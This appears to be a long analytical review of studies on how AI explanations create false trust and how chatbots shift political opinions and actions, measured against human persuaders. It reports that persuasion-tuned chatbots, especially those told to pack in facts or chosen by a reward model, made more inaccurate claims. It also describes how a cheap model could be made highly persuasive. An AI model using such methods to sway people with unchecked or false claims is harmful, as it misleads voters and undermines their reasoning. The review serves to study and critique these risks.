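An explanation that helps people understand should make them more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether AI explanations do this, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who had finished high school, so that they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

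| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning in full | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Showing people an argument for the answer raised their acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance. The group that saw no explanation also had the highest share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is how the researchers measured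 "false trust". Showing arguments on both sides looks most promising, but that result also needs a larger experiment.

After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the time for the model's actual reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards to justify an answer it had not produced. The model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reaches an answer, but an argument made up later by another model is surely a worse one.

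*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

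People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

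The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts people, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. People also chose when to consult it, and may have done so when they were least sure. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it comes from random assignment. Shaw and Nave also acknowledge that it is reasonable to rely on a tool that usually gets such puzzles right. When they paid people for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% without pay or feedback.

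People's confidence was 77 out of 100 with ChatGPT and 65 without it, although their average accuracy was only about 5 points higher with it. In the third experiment, which measured confidence separately for each puzzle, people were no less confident when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers. However, they were rating confidence in their answers, not how well they understood them. Every wrong answer also came with a short rationale, so the experiments can't show whether the answer alone would have been as convincing. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as evidence that AI has become a third mode of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation. But people also copy answers from classmates they consider clever, so the results don't require a new mode of thought.

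### Illusions among scientists

Experts may make the same mistakes. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists who use AI to predict or explain something may overestimate how well they understand it, which is the illusion of explanatory depth again. They may also have an illusion of exploratory breadth, thinking they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may have an illusion of objectivity, thinking the tools have no point of view, or represent all points of view, when the tools reflect the people who built them and the data they were trained on.

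Only the first of these is about a person's own grasp of an explanation. The other two are mistakes about a field of research, and a scientist could make them even if she understood all her results. Messeri and Crockett offer an argument, not an experiment, and the evidence above comes mostly from students and paid volunteers working on unfamiliar topics. Scientists know more about their subject and have colleagues who look for their errors, but they also rely on one another for most of what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in a source's authority makes matters worse, because people may assume that a shallow explanation is deep.

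### Which mechanism has the best evidence?

The best-supported mechanism is that explanations raise perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues measured this directly and found the effect in every scenario, and the conversations in *Learning Through Dialogue* also support it. It remains unclear how much of the increase is an illusion. Ease is the next best-supported mechanism. Previews and quick retrieval both raised confidence in experiments, but these tested web search, not chatbots. There is less support for the idea that putting in less effort adds to the illusion.

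The evidence that people mistake knowledge they can easily look up for their own ranks third. Several research teams have found that searching raises confidence, but the effect was small when Mattes and Pieschl compared confidence with performance, and familiarity may explain some of it. The evidence that explanations make wrong answers convincing is the weakest. Shaw and Nave leave little doubt that people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but only Palod and colleagues compared wrong answers with and without an explanation, and the difference they found was too small to rely on.

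## How far can a conversation with AI move political opinions?

In the invented example, ten minutes with a chatbot raised a woman's support for a land tax by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Experiments on real political questions have measured average effects from about 3 points to more than 20. Much of that variation comes from differences in the topic and in what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

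### Three elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few lines about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received what the person had written and could search the internet. After three rounds of messages, people rated their preference again. The exchange took about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

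People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump afterward than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The gaps there were about 10 points when the chatbots could argue freely. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day.

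| Gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots | Preference (points out of 100) | Share voting for the first candidate (percentage points) | Share voting for the second candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris, Trump | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada: Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland: Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

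The election experiments had no neutral conversation as a control, so each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. The chatbots mainly moved people who initially supported the other side. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). A chatbot that moved opposing voters by 10 points and existing supporters hardly at all would shift an evenly divided electorate by only about 5 points on average.

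David Rand, a senior member of the research team, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. The net gain for a candidate was smaller. In Canada, the share planning to vote for Carney rose by 5 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot, and Poilievre's share rose by 7 points after a conversation with the pro-Poilievre chatbot.

In the United States, talking to a chatbot that favored their own candidate also made supporters say they were more likely to vote. Their stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 points out of 100 among Harris supporters and by 2.6 among Trump supporters. There was no clear effect of this kind in Canada.

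It is unclear whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that they did. But according to Lin and colleagues' description of the method, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its instructions to persuade in the debriefing. If participants believed the chatbot was neutral, an openly partisan campaign chatbot might be less persuasive.

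The effects were larger in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. This experiment did include a control chatbot for people who started with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked to the control. Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points less favourable than their control group. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against it. These groups were small, and the effect on strong opponents could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points. Still, it makes sense that people change their minds more easily about a drug law they have rarely thought about than about Donald Trump.

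#### Which side's chatbots made more false claims?

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. In the US experiment, a separate AI system with web access rated the messages' accuracy from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot's first messages scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and the gap narrowed as conversations went on. When Lin and colleagues had twelve other models write opening replies to the same participants, the pro-Trump replies were again less accurate.

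The researchers tested the scoring system on 207 news articles, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. A panel of about 800 Democrats and Republicans also broadly agreed with its ratings of the chatbots' statements. But the system gave some statements low scores because they were opinions, rather than because they were false. For example, it gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency because it was "subjective and heavily biased". The size of the imbalance is therefore less certain than its direction.

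### The comparison with political advertising

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choice. Bailey and Torres describe the shift among Trump supporters as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Rand told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

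The fourfold figure overstates the chatbot's advantage because it uses the shift among people who started on the other side. Half of the 2.9-point gap, or about 1.5 points, is a better guess at one chatbot's effect on the average voter. A conversation also takes several minutes and requires the voter's cooperation, whereas an advertisement can reach someone who is watching football.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by testing chatbots and a human advocate in the same experiment. They randomly assigned Americans to talk with a chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making pro-immigration arguments, or watch a video with no politics in it. The chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage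 points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5.

On a second issue, the chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault left the human video for this issue blank, so Chen and colleagues instead used the result of an earlier experiment, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the participants. This makes the second comparison weaker than the first.

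The video, a short advertisement, moved opinion by a surprising 13.5 percentage points in a survey, while advertisements in real campaigns move votes by less than one. Opinions on college tuition are probably easier to change than votes, and paid participants watch to the end and answer immediately. Whatever inflates the video's effect in a survey presumably inflates the chatbot's too, so the ratio between them is more useful than the 20 points. The chatbots were about 1.5 times as effective as the video on immigration and 2.3 times on the minimum wage, though they had more time to make their case.

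Chen and colleagues also compared models from four companies. In their second experiment, with 6,157 people, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The average effect was 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. A Claude model also had the largest effect in the first experiment, and Grok had the smallest on average. The differences between models next to each other in the ranking are small enough to be due to chance. Even the least persuasive model had a large effect, so a campaign's choice of model matters less than whether it can get voters to talk to one.

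### Chatbots against human persuaders

Unlike a video, a person can reply, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and gave the humans strong reasons to do well. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, chatted by text with a human or a chatbot without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuading chatbots used the instructions that had worked best in an earlier experiment with 19 models.

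| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | £24 an hour, the same prizes, about £8 more per conversation | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 more per conversation, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
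| 43 of those debaters after coaching | As before, with about £10 more per conversation and another eight hours of preparation | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | None | about 13 |

The debaters had even chosen the policy positions, by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, well below the chatbots' average.

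For the coaching, the researchers gave debaters a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

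In the next test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the chatbot to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had typically taken 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbot had produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the chatbot's effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world and had trained against it. Its lead had therefore come from its greater speed and length, but the test changed both together, so it can't show which mattered more.

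The rules slightly limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. A campaign's staff could do both. Canvassers also work face to face or by voice, and their skills may not carry over to a chat window. The result is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers but weak evidence about a neighbour canvassing in person.

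#### Why an earlier review found no difference

However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found effectively no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 SD).

The results behind this average differed widely, and chance could not account for about three quarters of the variation, so AI was probably ahead in some settings and behind in others. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation. No single factor was statistically significant. Together, the three accounted for most of the variation, but with only twelve results, a combination of factors can fit well by luck.

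The review's search ended in May 2025, and seven of its twelve comparisons tested older models writing a single message. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write under 200 words, and two used GPT-4 to write something longer. With only one message, AI has no chance to answer objections, and the limit on length removes the advantage that mattered most against the debaters.

Newer models probably also explain some of the change. Nearly half of the review's participants came from one study by a team that included Chen, Kalla and Le, which compared Claude with campaign advertisements and found no clear difference in persuasiveness. When the three tested newer models in a similar setting, they found the chatbots more persuasive. The review fairly summarizes how persuasive short AI messages were a few years ago, but it is a poor guide to long conversations with recent models.

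### From opinions to actions

Two research teams have also tested whether chatbots can get people to act. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. People were giving away part of a small sum they had just received, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to sign up for £10 a month.

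*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

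Compared with a chat about something neutral, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. In the second, the share who gave their charity money to the organisation rather than another charity rose by 6.1 percentage points. Signing is easy, especially after seven minutes of being asked, but it is still an action rather than a rating on a scale.

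#### Did a change in attitude predict a change in action?

The researchers compared versions of the chatbot that used different models and instructions, and found little relationship between how much a version changed attitudes and how many signatures it collected. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the researchers could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. The true correlation in the first experiment could plausibly be as high as 0.5. These correlations also compare chatbot versions, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

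Other results from the same experiments are better evidence for this. In the first, instructing the AI to use facts about the issue changed support for the petition much more than other instructions did (0.20 SD against 0.07), but increased signatures by about the same amount (12 percentage points against 13). Attitudes also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did.

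The US election experiment had a similar split, with chatbots changing the preferences of opponents and making supporters keener to vote. A campaign may care more about the second effect, which an experiment that measures only opinions would miss.

### How long the changes last

Most of the figures so far come from questions people answered minutes after the conversation. In the US election experiment, 84% of participants rated the candidates again more than a month later, and Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect remained.

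That figure depends on an unusual calculation. The researchers took each person's change straight after the conversation and estimated that 34% of it remained at the follow-up. The calculation doesn't account for which chatbot the person had talked to, so someone who moved towards Harris after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and stayed there, would count as evidence that persuasion lasts. In a simpler comparison, between people who had talked to opposing chatbots, 26% of the original gap remained. That was about three quarters of a point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

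Lin and colleagues reply that the plain comparison was unlikely to detect an effect that had shrunk so much, and their simulations support this. Their argument is a good reason not to conclude that the effect vanished, but it doesn't show that the effect lasted. The gap in the share planning to vote for Harris was still 3 percentage points, while the gap for Trump had disappeared.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) reports research at the University of Waterloo in Canada that followed people for 18 weeks. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated their support for letting people buy and sell kidneys, using a scale from 1 to 9. Most then had a short exchange with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot raised support by a little over half a point, and the control group's average hardly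 changed.

The chatbot's effect, measured as the difference from the control group, was no longer statistically significant at seven weeks or at eighteen. Sheen sees evidence of lasting change because people who had talked to the chatbot were still about 0.3 points above where they had started after eighteen weeks. That rise was statistically significant, but it isn't a comparison with the control group. Only 350 people answered the last survey, so an effect of a few tenths of a point would have been hard to detect. The result is compatible with either half or none of the effect lasting.

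The best evidence on whether these effects last comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policy positions again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

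This follow-up used the plain comparison with a control group and had enough people to detect a small effect. About six sevenths of the effect disappeared, but some of it lasted for months, which would be odd if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The decline may well be similar for other topics, but the shorter follow-ups are too imprecise to confirm that.

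An effect that fades can still matter in the last week of a close election, when a campaign needs voters to stay persuaded only until they vote. The follow-up also measured what remained of the effect after brief contact with a chatbot in a study. Many people now talk to a chatbot every week, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

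## What makes a chatbot persuasive, and what does that do to accuracy?

Averages such as the 13 points that chatbots achieved against human persuaders cover models with different sizes, training and instructions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied these features to find out which ones affect persuasion. It was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time.

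In three experiments, 42,357 adults in the UK gave 76,977 responses, with many people taking part more than once. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The 707 positions were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning. People could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

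| What the researchers changed | Effect before the change (points out of 100) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies: small open model | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| The same: large open model | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| The same: commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
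| An instruction to use facts instead of a basic instruction | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The paper's summary reports that post-training, meaning further training to make a model behave in a chosen way, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. These are relative gains. The 51% comes from the small open model, whose effect rose from 5.93 points to 8.97:

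(8.97 − 5.93) ÷ 5.93 = 0.51

That is a gain of 3 points on the 100-point scale. The 27% is a gain of 2.3 points, from 8.34 to 10.60.

### Conversation, model size and personal data

Some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting. Chatting moved opinions 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. A nine-minute chat can also include more material than a 200-word argument, so these differences don't show how much the back-and-forth itself contributed.

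The conversation's advantage over the short message had nearly disappeared a month later. Among people who answered again, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues emphasise that more than a third of the conversation's effect remained.

Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes other research in which neither conversations nor customised messages worked better than a single basic argument, even at first. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that one tailored message reduced belief in a conspiracy theory nearly as much as a whole dialogue.

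To study the effect of model size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave open models, which anyone can download and modify, identical training in holding a conversation. They measured size by the computing power used in a model's initial training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.8 points in persuasiveness. The commercial models, which their developers had trained further in undisclosed ways, showed no reliable pattern. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers treat the two as equal in size. Their trend line predicts a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

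They conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from size. That is reasonable for companies that already have the largest models, but size still matters a lot. The smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points and the largest open model by 8.7, a bigger difference than any instruction or training method made. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so post-training is only the likely explanation for why one was more persuasive.

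Personal data added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness. Some chatbots received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and some also received details such as age, ideology and party. The researchers tried three ways of using this information, and none increased persuasion by more than 1 point. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that Lin and colleagues also detected no gain from personalisation in their election experiments. These studies tested only the effect of giving a chatbot a profile of the person, and any chatbot can still adapt to what the person writes during the conversation.

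### Training and instructions

The researchers tried two methods of post-training for persuasion. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. This was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation in progress would turn out to be.

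Suppose the woman asking about the land tax objects that landlords would raise rents. The persuading model drafts at least twelve replies, the reward model predicts how persuasive each would be, and she sees only the one with the highest score. The same thing happens after her next message. The gain in persuasiveness comes from discarding the weaker drafts, since this process doesn't train the persuading model.

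This method made the small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without a large company's safeguards. Those people would also need something like those 56,283 conversations, with opinions measured before and after. The method did much less for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and left less to choose between. The 51% is for a weak model, so a campaign already using one of the best models would probably gain far less.

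To test prompting, the researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views at length before arguing. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, but that doesn't show that they fail when humans use them. For instance, a story about personal experience may be less persuasive from a chatbot, which has no such experience.

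### Do more facts make a chatbot more persuasive?

Because the factual instruction succeeded, the researchers examined information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted 466,769 such claims across all the messages. In a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

Versions of the chatbot that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not between people.

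Newer models fit the pattern too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Their chatbots made about 37 claims per conversation without limits on speed or length. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the same persuasion prompt as the *Science* study. The model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the *Science* study, though the two studies differed in other ways.

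The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, so these results don't prove that the number of claims causes the persuasion. An instruction to use facts may also make replies longer, more relevant or more confident, and any of these could be what changes people's minds.

The *Science* study's supplementary tables show that when both models had the factual instruction, Grok 3 made about 24 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but was only about 1.4 points more persuasive. At 0.3 points per claim, the difference should have been about 7 points. Perhaps extra claims stop adding to persuasion after a certain number, or perhaps Grok's claims were less persuasive because far fewer of them were accurate.

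Experiments that take facts away are better evidence that facts cause persuasion. Argyle reports that Lin and colleagues' election chatbots were substantially less persuasive when told not to use facts. Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time in chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories. Roughly halving the length of the replies did not substantially weaken the persuasive effect, and the only change that did was telling the chatbot to argue without facts or reasoning.

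That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra claim adds to persuasion, although halving the length may have left most of the important claims in place. But chatbots did stop being more persuasive than debaters when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed them down and cut their replies much more sharply. So there is good evidence that using facts makes chatbots more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the sheer number of claims does.

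Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without considering each one. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

As the petition experiments showed, facts do more to change opinions than to get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' first experiment, versions of the chatbot that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not collect more signatures (−0.15). In the second experiment, the instruction to use facts raised the share of people who signed by 16 percentage points, the smallest increase among eight strategies. Letting the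 model combine all the strategies raised the share by 24 points.

### The cost in accuracy

To check the chatbots' claims, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' cutoff for accurate. But several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

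| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual instruction instead of others, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.6 | −16 |
| Factual instruction instead of others, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | +5.0 | −10 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −13 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +5 |
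| Ten times the computing power, open models with identical training | +1.8 | +5 |

The last row is an exception, because larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy comes from particular ways of making a chatbot persuasive, above all telling it to use many facts.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation with the other instructions, and 78% were accurate. It made more than 25 with the factual instruction, and 62% were accurate. If the numbers were exactly 10 and 25, people given the factual version would hear about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

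David Rand, who worked on the study, has an explanation that fits those numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, he says that a chatbot can run out of accurate evidence, and then "it has to start grasping at straws and making up claims".

The researchers also estimated the effect of using the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data. Conversations with those settings moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

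Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are also concerned that some newer and larger commercial models were less accurate than older ones. In the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 83% for the much older GPT-3.5. But GPT-4.5 reached 81% in the third experiment, so this comparison is weak evidence of a decline. In later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. Developers may therefore be able to make a chatbot that is both persuasive and fairly accurate.

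#### Do the false claims help?

The *Science* study directly tested whether using made-up information makes a chatbot more persuasive. The largest Llama model was 0.7 points less persuasive when told to use made-up information than when given the ordinary factual instruction, a difference that could be chance. This suggests that lying doesn't help, but the test was weak because the instruction to use made-up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

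They also compared versions of the chatbot by how many claims each made and how many of those were inaccurate. When the total number of claims was the same, versions with more inaccurate claims were never clearly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were clearly less so. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost no gain. However, models that make more mistakes may also argue badly in other ways, particularly the small models in the first experiment.

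These results don't support Argyle's statement that false information persuaded people just as well as true information. The later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues support it better, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) suggests this is because a claim may only need to look like a fact to persuade people. But none of the analyses that count true and false claims come from an experiment that randomly assigned those claims.

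False claims are most likely a by-product of making many claims. Replacing a true claim with a false one doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive, but it may not make it much less persuasive either, because people are bad at noticing. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

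People's sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. That feeling is close to perceived understanding, so a persuasive conversation may both change someone's opinion and give them unearned confidence. The researchers didn't test what people understood, so they can't say how often this happens.

### Is persuasion by many facts legitimate?

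Some researchers find these results reassuring. Ethan Porter, who studies misinformation and politics at George Washington University, told Scientific American that facts can be "the bedrock of successful persuasion", even when they conflict with what someone already believes. If a chatbot changes the woman's mind about the land tax by giving her relevant evidence, it has treated her as someone who can weigh reasons. Appeals to moral values or a sense of belonging worked less well in the *Science* study. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, people still learned from GPT-4o when it had instructions to persuade them.

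*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion more strictly, as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence while being open about one's goals. A person is rationally persuaded only if the evidence holds up when she scrutinizes it. Manipulation undermines her ability to reason and decide for herself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation in practice.

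A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation makes one about every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spends typing, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable to tell what matters most. If people then treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, they are not responding to the reasons themselves.

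On the present evidence, the most persuasive settings in the *Science* study fall short of rational persuasion, even though they rely on facts. Hardly anyone checks what their doctor tells them, but it is still sensible to listen because a doctor is usually right and is trying to help. The same trust isn't justified for a chatbot that is instructed to win an argument and whose claims are accurate only 62% of the time.

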